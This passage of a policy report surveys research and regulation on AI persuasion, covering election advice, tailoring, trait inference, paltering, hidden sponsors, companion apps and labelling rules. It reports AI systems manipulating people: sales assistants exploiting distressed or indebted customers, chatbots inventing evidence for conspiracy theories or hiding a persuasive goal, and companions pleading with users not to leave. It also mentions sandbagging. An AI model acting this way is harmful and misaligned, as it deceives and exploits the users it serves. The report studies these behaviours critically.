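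### Assistants that already have an audience

General-purpose assistants already have a large audience. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by researchers working with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of US adults said they had used AI for election-related information, depending on the question. Even 8% is about 21 million people, about 600 times the number of conversations that Vector had. Many of them may only have wanted practical information, such as when the polls closed.

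In the weeks before the midterms, Yale researchers studied about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least once a week. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports that 36% of them asked a chatbot for help choosing a candidate. After users shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The study didn't assess whether the recommendations were accurate or biased.

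The Princeton audit seems to contradict this, but it asked one question at a time, which may miss most of the advice that people get. Just before the election, 160 people in five states sent fixed questions through their own ChatGPT accounts, and only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote contained an outright recommendation. Each of those questions gave only one priority, such as the cost of living, while the Yale participants could explain their positions over several messages.

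When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier conversations, its answers leaned slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. That might reinforce people's views a little but is unlikely to convert anyone. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026) repeated the audit a week after the election and found that ChatGPT named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers. Most of those 34 favoured Democrats. OpenAI can evidently make ChatGPT more or less likely to give such advice, and its choices apply to everyone who uses it.

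The results from Kalla's covert chatbot may not apply well to these conversations. Someone who asks for help with their vote has raised the subject and wants an answer, much like the shoppers who wanted a book. Nobody has shown that a developer has secretly set its assistant to favour one party, but if one did, the effect on someone asking for help might be closer to 21 points than to 1.

Outsiders can also influence an assistant's answers by changing the sources it uses. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transit board near Denver who found that chatbots had no information about his election. He arranged profiles on the election website Ballotpedia for himself and his opponents. That helped voters, but a propagandist could try to plant false material in the same way.

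AI can even reach people who never ask it about politics. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* describes an Oxford-led study of tools that rewrite or explain social media posts. Models from several companies changed the positions posts expressed, even when told to preserve their meaning, and often shifted them in the same direction, such as towards gun control. The researchers also recreated X's "Explain this post" feature and found it more supportive of posts against abortion than of posts for abortion rights. They traced the difference to a single instruction to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. In simulations based on real networks from X and Facebook, small shifts like these gradually moved opinion across whole communities, though simulated readers may be easier to sway than real ones.

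## Does tailoring a message to its audience make it more dangerous?

A chatbot that has helped someone for a year with her cover letters, medical questions and divorce knows far more about her than a political canvasser does. Many people fear that a model could use such knowledge to find the one argument that would persuade her. Before chatbots, people had the same fear about Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target political advertisements during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Researchers still disagree about how well that kind of targeting works.

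Talk of "targeting" often lumps together four abilities. Suppose a company sells high-interest loans:

- **Selecting an audience:** it advertises only to people who have recently searched for payday loans.
- **Tailoring to known traits:** it writes one advertisement for students and another for parents.
- **Inferring traits:** its chatbot guesses from a customer's messages about overtime and a broken boiler that she is short of money, though she never said so.
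- **Exploiting a vulnerability:** when she mentions that her mother has died, the chatbot offers her a loan for the funeral.

Selection can matter a great deal even if the message never changes. Imagine that one voter in five is undecided, and that an advertisement wins over 10% of undecided voters but only 1% of the rest. It would win over 2,800 of 100,000 voters chosen at random, but 10,000 if all 100,000 were undecided. In *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, Madsen and Pilditch (2018) also found in computer simulations that campaigns gained an advantage by targeting voters who already leaned towards the candidate. But campaigns had voter databases long before language models, so the newer worry is mostly about the other three abilities.

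### Does tailoring persuade?

Four experiments on tailoring seem to contradict one another. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had versions of ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals to suit people's personalities or moral values. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write 200-word political messages for 8,587 Americans. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans debate GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. The fourth is the large *Science* study of December 2025.

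| Study | What the model knew | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Usually one personality trait or moral value | Mostly messages written for a different kind of person | The matching message did significantly better in 20 of 33 tests |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine facts, such as age, job and party | An untailored message | Opinions moved 4.8 points with tailoring and 6.2 without, a gap that could be chance |
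| Salvi and colleagues | Gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and party | Human opponents who lacked this information | GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of the debates where the two differed |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | The person's starting opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine more facts | The same kind of conversation without tailoring | 0.43 points extra on average, and never more than 1 |

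Much of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline. In most of their tests, Matz and colleagues compared matching messages with mismatched ones, checking, for example, whether extraverts preferred an iPhone advertisement written for extraverts to one written for introverts. They acknowledge that people could prefer the matching message just because the other one put them off. Hackenburg and Margetts included messages tailored to the wrong traits, and these moved opinions by only 3.1 points. On support for NATO, tailoring would have looked clearly successful if they had not also tested an untailored message. Correctly tailored messages were 4.7 points more persuasive than incorrectly tailored ones but 2.8 points less persuasive than the untailored message.

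In their last experiment, Matz and colleagues compared personalised advertisements with generic ones. The personalised ones raised the amount that people said they would pay for a weekend in Rome by $117, but had no clear effect for Nike trainers. Perhaps it is easier to tailor an advertisement for a city than for a shoe. Nobody had to pay the amount they stated. Most of the other tests asked people how persuasive they found a message, which is easier to change than what they believe.

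The 64.4% figure from Salvi and colleagues compares GPT-4 with personal data to people without it, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had without the data. The figure is converted from an odds ratio. The odds of moving towards the opponent's side were 1.81 times as high against GPT-4 with the data as against a person, and 1.81 ÷ 2.81 is 64.4%. Without the data, GPT-4 had an odds ratio of 1.22, which could be chance. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives about 1.49 for the tailoring itself, equivalent to winning roughly 60% of the time. With only 150 debates in each group, that result was barely statistically significant (P = 0.04).

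The format may also have made tailoring more useful. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its point carefully, and information about the opponent might help with that. In the *Science* study, a model that could make 25 claims in one conversation would probably include a suitable one without any information about the person.

The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who worked on the ChatGPT advertisements, have another explanation. They argue that tailoring a message to someone's age or job should do nothing if she doesn't care much about either, and that it is better to tailor to personality and moral values. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their result doesn't prove that tailoring fails, and they expect later experiments to find some advantage. But the *Science* study gave models the participants' own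 reasons for their opinions, which ought to be more useful for tailoring than almost anything in a voter file, and the gain was still less than half a point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Tailoring can even make a message less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide whether to approve a flood-protection budget for an invented city, first with advice from experts and then again after a chat with an assistant that argued against the experts. Some assistants announced that they would explain things in terms of the person's job or hobbies, and some were warm, with praise and emojis. The assistant that did neither was the most persuasive. Most people who had first approved the budget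 changed their minds, whichever assistant they talked to.

Yazan and colleagues also describe the election experiments by Hause Lin's team. When the team compared strategies after three experiments, personalisation looked most effective. They then ran a fourth experiment with a group that received no personalised answers, and found no significant difference.

The *Science* study deserves the most weight because it is by far the largest and isolates the effect of tailoring. Its conversations moved opinions by around 10 points, of which tailoring contributed roughly half a point.

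### An assistant that remembers

Each of those models interacted with a person for only a single session. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third's received neither. All three groups felt closer to the model over the five days, and memory had no detectable effect on that increase.

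Some results hinted that memory matters. In a final task, people whose model had remembered them accepted, on average, about half a suggestion more from an AI than the third group did, but only among the plausible suggestions. The rate at which they revealed personal details also grew faster from day to day. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues did not correct these two results for the number of comparisons they made, so either could be due to chance. If the second is real, an assistant with memory would gradually collect more of the personal details used to tailor messages.

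That study tested five days of relationship advice from a model with nothing to sell, which is weak evidence about what a system built to persuade could do. *MERIT* (2026) describes one designed to persuade the same person over several years. It keeps a record of past conversations, the person's current trust and receptiveness, which strategies have worked on them, and how they negotiate. A good car salesman remembers the same things about his regular customers, but he can't do it for a million people.

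### Guessing who someone is

People tell chatbots a lot about themselves. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in about a third of the messages. They then deleted every message in which a volunteer stated personal details such as age, gender or religion, and asked a freely available model to guess who had written the rest.

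On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model found every case and made no false guesses, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. For most people whose country or gender the model guessed correctly, it needed only the first 5% of their history.

The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It took 165 of the 360 women for men, often because they had asked technical questions, and it did not identify anyone aged 45 or over. In a smaller Indian group, it scored only 0.52 for voting preference, though this was better than the 0.46 it scored using the same people's Google searches. Personality may be even harder to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on 555 interviews and found that they had limited ability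 to predict the speakers' scores on a standard personality test. So the traits that Teeny and Matz consider most useful for persuasion may be among the hardest to guess, at least for the models of 2025.

Tailoring a message to the wrong traits can make it less persuasive. In an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, such messages had only half the effect of untailored ones. A campaign that relied on a model's guesses about people's traits might do worse than one that sent everyone the same text.

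### Pressing on a weakness

A model can exploit someone's debts or grief without having to guess at them if the person has just mentioned them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants for businesses that wanted to sell something. The nine open models pushed the product in 13.9% of their replies without a sales goal, 54.1% with an explicit goal, and 69.3% when the instructions also added an incentive.

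Under the explicit goal, the assistants also exploited customers in difficulty more often. The rate rose by 6.7 percentage points when the customer mentioned being distressed and by 10.4 when money was tight. For the newest Gemini model, the increases were 19.4 and 21.6 points. The rate fell slightly when customers knew little about the product, and having nobody to ask for advice made no difference. One model, GPT-6.1 Sol, pushed customers in at most 2.1% of replies. It advised a customer short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

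These figures measure propensity, so they don't show how many real customers would have given in. Even so, they are more worrying than the results of the persuasion experiments, whose averages could hide a large effect on the few people who are recently bereaved or behind on the rent.

### If the average gain is small

A half-point gain in persuasiveness is a poor reason to restrict tailoring, but other reasons to restrict it don't depend on that gain.

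One concern is privacy. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from a single conversation. If an employer learned about someone's depression that way, it would harm her even if nobody tried to persuade her of anything. Deleting names from the transcript wouldn't prevent such inferences. Zaman and Garimella cite legal scholars who argue that data-protection law gives people rights over the data companies collect, but almost none over what companies infer.

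Tailoring can also be used to exploit people. Selling a funeral loan to a grieving woman is wrong even if the pitch is no better than average, and she may have much more to lose than other customers.

The last problem is that nobody can compare promises made in private. A candidate's chatbot could tell a landlord that the candidate will abolish rent control, and tell his tenant that the candidate will keep it. Politicians have always varied their speeches, but a reporter could go to both rallies and compare what was said. Matz and colleagues expect it to be nearly impossible to reconstruct what each person saw, and suggest holding the advertiser's account or the platform to a general standard of truthfulness instead. Publishing every transcript would expose voters' private conversations, so a better rule might require campaigns to publish the instructions they give their chatbots.

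Tailoring often just makes information clearer. A newly diagnosed diabetic can do more with advice about the food she cooks than with a general leaflet, and a first-time voter may need a ballot measure explained in simpler words than a lawyer does. Matz and colleagues list vaccination and voting among the behaviors tailored messages could encourage, but their own evidence for health is weak, since tailoring their messages about exercise had no significant benefit. If tailoring adds little persuasive force, it does little to help either clinics or propagandists persuade people. Clinics still gain if their patients understand more, though the experiments on persuasion didn't measure understanding.

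So a general ban on tailoring would give up a real benefit for very little protection. The other reasons support narrower rules on which data a persuader may use and what it may do with someone's misfortune. Rules on data must also depend on the purpose, because the diabetic's clinic can't help her without her medical history.

### The EU's rules on political targeting

The European Union has tried a rule of this kind for politics. Regulation 2024/900 requires labels and lets online political advertisers target people with personal data only if the data came from those people and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. It forbids profiling based on sensitive data, such as health, religion, ethnicity or political opinions, even with consent. It also forbids targeting people who are more than a year below voting age. These limits cover how advertisers select an audience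 and some of what they infer about it, but do less to restrict a chatbot that adjusts its argument during a conversation.

The largest platforms chose to leave the market. Meta stopped delivering political, electoral and social-issue advertisements in the EU on 6 October 2025, after complaining of "unworkable requirements" in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). Google left too, objecting that the definition of a political advertisement was too broad to apply reliably at scale, according to Reporter.gr's *TTPA*, which also notes that TikTok and LinkedIn already had bans. The Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa* attributes the departures to fear of fines, which can reach 6% of annual income. Yet when Bulgaria was preparing to vote in April 2026, its government still hadn't named an authority to impose them.

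Some political advertisers have got past Meta's ban. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) describes research on Cyprus's 2026 parliamentary election that found at least 2,457 election-related advertisements on Meta's platforms. One candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. Meta asked buyers whether an advertisement was political but didn't check whether they were candidates. Google verified the identity of each account, and the researchers found only one advertiser who had got through.

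Critics also think that the rules hurt the wrong parties. The monitoring group Who Targets Me reports in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) that the far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of political spending on the major platforms in the three months before Germany's 2025 election, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. The group argues that the EU should have kept to transparency and checks on advertisers, and that adding limits on targeting drove the platforms out of political advertising. In Belgium, however, the far-right Vlaams Belang had paid for a third of the Flemish parties' advertising on Facebook and Instagram, according to Reporter.gr. Nobody has measured whether the missing advertisements changed any election result.

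The loss of a public record is clearer. Paid advertisements on these platforms were labelled with their sponsor's name and kept in a searchable archive, so a journalist could compare what a party told different groups. Influencers' posts and private conversations with chatbots have no such archive. The regulation remains in force, and the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) announced a meeting on 4 November to review early experience and make compliance easier.

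A week after that date, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act for commerce. EU law already bans online platforms from targeting advertisements by sensitive data, and the proposal would extend the ban to all websites and apps, according to the law firm Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It also comes closer than the political rules to addressing exploitation. If a practice mainly affects vulnerable people, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, regulators would judge its fairness by its effect on an average member of that group. This includes people made vulnerable by their personal circumstances, according to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A company whose assistant pushes harder when customers mention debt would then struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen this, since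 researchers have measured that tendency in most of the models they tested. The proposal still has to pass through the EU's legislative process, and it would not apply to a political campaign whose chatbot did the same to a voter.

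## Is a ban on deception enough?

Limits on data and targeting don't cover what a model may write once it has someone's attention. The simplest rule would let it argue for anything to anyone, as long as it never states a falsehood. This rule is politically neutral and would allow a health service to promote vaccination.

A ban on false statements is narrower than a ban on deception, because people can deceive with true statements. A man selling a car may mention that it passed its inspection in March and keep quiet about the crash in April. A checker can apply the narrower ban by testing each claim, but applying the wider one requires judging what the buyer came to believe and whether the seller intended it.

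### Telling a model to be accurate

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the narrow rule. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, usually for five to ten minutes, and the participant rated their belief again. The model's instructions allowed it to invent evidence in three of the four experiments and required accurate and truthful arguments in the other.

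| Model | Free to invent evidence? | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | Yes | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | Yes | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, standard | No | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
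| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

When these models could lie, they promoted conspiracy theories about as well as they refuted them. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its harmful effect by about 60% and made no significant difference to how well it argued against the theories.

Part of the reduction came from the model changing sides. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to do so, often because it started setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as before. Costello and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to the model changing sides, but their figures suggest that its weaker arguments contributed about as much.

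This seems to conflict with the *Science* study, in which made-up facts added no persuasive power. The topics probably explain the difference. Someone arguing about rail fares can find true facts for either side, whereas an automated fact-checker rated 91% of these conspiracy theories as false. A model that has to be accurate can offer little evidence that the moon landing was a hoax. If this explanation is right, an accuracy rule protects people most when the evidence strongly favors one side, and much less in an ordinary political argument.

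Corrections also worked. In the first experiment, some people heard a chatbot argue for a theory. The researchers then told them it might have lied and had a second chatbot rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, and the second chatbot had the whole transcript and the first chatbot's instructions. People misled outside an experiment are unlikely to get a similar correction.

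People were also less willing to spread the theories than to believe them. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the chat. Hearing the case against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, but hearing the case for it from Claude or Grok raised that share by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance.

An accuracy instruction in a prompt restrains only the customers who choose to include it, and a propagandist would leave it out. The results for GPT-5.2, which the researchers also tested in the fourth experiment, are more useful to developers because the model behaved as if it already had the instruction. When the researchers told it to promote a theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. Belief in the theory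 fell by 14 points on average. Any such constraint still depends on whether the model can distinguish true claims from false ones, which is harder for today's news than for established events such as the moon landing.

### Misleading with the truth

Even under the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points. Most of its claims were accurate in each of the first three experiments, and belief rose even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. Researchers call this *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks.

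Ordinary training may encourage paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. When Liang and colleagues tested two small Llama models as shopping assistants, versions trained to satisfy users paltered much more than the originals. The harm associated with paltering, measured by how well shoppers' choices served them, nearly doubled. After training, it exceeded the harm from unsupported claims. These models were small and old, so the effect may not be the same size in current ones.

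A ban on paltering would be hard to enforce. When Liang and colleagues asked people to identify it and three other kinds of misleading text, agreement among the raters ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rater has to know what the writer left out and whether it mattered. It also matters whether readers know whom the writer works for, as with the one-sided brief for rent control.

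### A hidden sponsor

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tests what happens when people don't know they are being persuaded. Its 2,012 participants, who all read e-books regularly, searched a catalogue of 5,495 titles for one to keep. Software randomly chose a fifth of the titles to be sponsored, and the researchers varied how the shop promoted them.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
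|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is an average across participants. Each participant scores the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

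Moving the shop into a chat made little difference until the chatbot began to persuade, and it rarely needed to lie. Outright invention was only about 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. The models mostly played down unsponsored books, adding caveats to them 55 points more often and giving them flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. These two habits were the most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book, though the association may not be causal because the models chose when to use them. A strict accuracy rule might have caught some of the embellishment of sponsored books, but it would not stop a chatbot from truthfully warning that an unsponsored novel starts slowly.

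The shoppers weren't obviously worse off. They could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who wanted to keep the book was only about 5 percentage points lower. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the rest. A real sponsor may well pay to promote something overpriced. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test in which Wu and colleagues found that most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator gently nudged them to.

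*Just Ask for a Table* also looks at how users can protect themselves, for example by asking for a comparison table. The most effective request, a single sentence, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models. But a traveller who doesn't suspect that a recommendation is sponsored has little reason to make the request.

The problem extends beyond shops. In Google DeepMind's manipulation study, a model with a hidden goal changed people's views on public policy even though its instructions forbade it to deceive anyone.

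### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some influence contains no claim that a fact-checker could assess. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o write the user's side of 1,200 short conversations, each ending in a goodbye, and classified the apps' replies.

Five of the six apps used emotional pressure, in 37.4% of their replies on average. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used it, so a companion app can evidently work without it. The study doesn't show whether the other companies designed the behaviour or their models learned it in training.

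De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each participant chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a plain farewell or a manipulative one. After the plain farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages. They sent 0.93 when the companion replied, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds.

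A rule against falsehoods might forbid a chatbot to claim that it exists solely for one user. But that was the weakest of the five tactics, and the strongest, suggesting that the chatbot has something to add, involves no falsehood if it does. People who stayed seemed to do so out of curiosity, or because they were annoyed and wanted to answer back, and there was no sign that they stayed because they enjoyed it. In a sample of those who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

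An extra minute and a half is a small harm, and nobody in this experiment had been attached to the chatbot for long. The result could be better or worse for someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. In another experiment, needy and coercive farewells increased people's desire to quit the app the most, so competition may discourage the crudest tactics, but it gives companies less reason to drop the curiosity hook.

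### Do labels help?

Labels could tell people who is speaking and why, but the simplest one, which identifies the author as an AI, doesn't seem to make a message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message about a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The gap between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. However, the word "expert" may have offset some distrust, and few real-world labels would include it.

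Earlier evidence on AI labels looked more promising, but people can rate an argument as less persuasive and still be moved by it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than identical ones with a human label. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar gap between perception and influence among 2,610 people who talked to a flattering chatbot. Warnings about the flattery made the chatbot seem less objective but did little to make people resist its advice, and a simple notice that it was an AI didn't even change how they saw it.

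*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment in which disclosing a chatbot's goal and instructions halved its persuasive effect. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to the same persuasive chatbot about a policy. Attitudes moved by 12.6 points among participants who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label. They moved by 6.3 points among the remaining participants, who also read that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion, that it had instructions to hide this, and what those instructions were. The AI label probably failed to reduce persuasion because at least 98% of participants knew they were talking to a chatbot even without it.

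The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop also revealed a purpose but had no significant effect. That comparison is limited because the researchers ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, and the results are uncertain enough to be consistent with a drop of about 12 points. They suggest that shoppers noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. A notice that quotes the chatbot's instructions is harder to misunderstand. But it may become easier to ignore with repetition, and the British participants had to keep it on screen for at least ten seconds.

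### What Article 50 requires

The EU has mostly chosen the weaker kind of label. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act* sets out its four duties:

- Providers of chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect its origin.
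- Organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it.
- Organisations that publish deepfakes, or certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI made them.

Providers with generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the business federation FEDIL notes.

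The duty to label published AI-generated text is narrow. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* explains that ordinary marketing copy usually falls outside it, as does text that a person has reviewed and a named person takes responsibility for. The rent-control brief needs no label if the director of the tenants' group properly edits it and puts her name to it.

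Article 50 is more useful when people don't know they are dealing with an AI. The Commission's draft guidelines extended the chatbot duty to AI agents that contact third parties, according to National Law Review's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*. An agent posing as a mother in a parents' group would breach that duty, even if everything it wrote about the school tax were true. A label would tell the parents something they didn't know, a situation the British experiment didn't test. But the people who run such agents are unlikely to add one voluntarily.

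But the bookshop's chatbot could comply with Article 50 by announcing that it is an AI, and so could a companion chatbot that begs its user to stay. Neither would have to disclose its purpose. The Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques applies only where there is significant harm, and a slightly more expensive flight or another minute of chat probably wouldn't qualify.

### A separate rule on purpose

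A ban on false statements would stop a chatbot from inventing evidence for a conspiracy theory, claiming to be human, or denying that it has a sponsor. But it wouldn't require the chatbot to mention the sponsor if nobody asked. A wider ban on deception might, but a regulator would have to prove that the silence was meant to mislead. It seems simpler to require disclosure of who is behind a persuasive chatbot and what it is trying to get people to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* suggests the EU's rules on political advertising as a template.

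The duty would have to fall on whoever deploys the model, because a developer may not know the real aim of a shop or campaign. Inspectors would need access to the deployer's instructions to the model, since the deployer could misrepresent them.

Disclosing a chatbot's instructions would hurt honest campaigns. The British participants who saw the instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it, and people might react the same way to a vaccination campaign. Its organisers could reasonably object that lives are at stake, but if knowing the chatbot's purpose would make a parent less convinced, that is a reason to tell her.

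Disclosure may not be enough for shopping, where people ignored the labels. The bookshop researchers suggest completely separating recommendations from commercial goals, or limiting the techniques that a sales assistant may use. Companion chatbots also need limits on their conduct. An app could state on every screen that its maker earns more when people stay longer, and its chatbot could still plead with a lonely user not to leave, so a rule would have to require the chatbot to accept it when a user says goodbye.

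## When does persuasive ability itself count as a severe risk?

The largest developers publish safety frameworks in which they promise extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, even if nobody has misused it yet. The frameworks mostly deal with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs on the same list. OpenAI removed it from its list in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added it to its own five months later.

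### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 to deal with catastrophic risks from increasingly powerful models (OpenAI, 2023). Persuasion was one of its four risk categories, and OpenAI rated models in each as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still rated high with safeguards in place.

The upper levels were extreme. A model at the high level would be about as persuasive as someone who can change opinion across a country. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the critical level, at which a model's content could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their own interests. No published experiment has come close to that. Even the AI that beat champion debaters moved opinions by about 13 points on average. The high level is harder to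 test for, because changing opinion across a country takes an audience as well as good arguments. An experiment in a chat window provides the audience, so it doesn't test whether the model could attract one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that version in April 2025 and concentrates on *severe harm*, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk passes five tests. The last column of the table below gives this report's assessment, based on the evidence in earlier sections.

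| Test | What OpenAI requires | How persuasion might do |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A path by which the capability could lead to severe harm | Probably passes: a campaign could talk many people out of a vaccine during an epidemic |
| Measurable | Evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful: experiments measure opinions and small sums of money, and automated tests disagree |
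| Severe | A plausible scenario in which the harm reaches the scale above | Unclear: nobody knows how to express a stolen election in deaths or dollars |
| Net new | Harm that nobody could cause at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Unclear: propaganda is old, but a patient debater for every voter would be new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly repair | Mostly fails: opinions tend to drift back, though an election result stands |

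OpenAI wrote only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without saying which criteria they failed to meet. It added that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

That explains why persuasion is no longer a tracked category, but not why OpenAI also left it off a second list created in the same document. This list, of *research categories*, covers capabilities that fail the five tests but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promised to keep studying how these might cause harm and to develop better ways of measuring them. The list includes nuclear weapons and *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Persuasion seems to belong there too, since the main difficulty is measuring it.

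The framework still covers some persuasion as part of other risks. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, another research category, includes successful *social engineering*, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. The framework therefore still covers a model's ability to persuade an employee to reveal a password during a cyberattack, but not its ability to persuade a million people not to vote.

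OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists how the company would deal with persuasion instead: through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. OpenAI was also helping to run C2PA, an industry group that develops standards for recording where media came from, and supporting bills on the subject in Florida and California. Records of a file's origin can expose a fake photograph, but they probably do less about a persuasive argument, because labeling an argument as AI-generated doesn't seem to make it less persuasive.

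OpenAI mainly gave up a check before release. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that OpenAI stopped assessing models beforehand for the risk that they might persuade or manipulate people, and would monitor for manipulation afterwards. Fortune (2025) reports that several outside experts praised the new framework's clearer risk categories, while others criticised its removal of persuasion.

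### Google DeepMind's threshold

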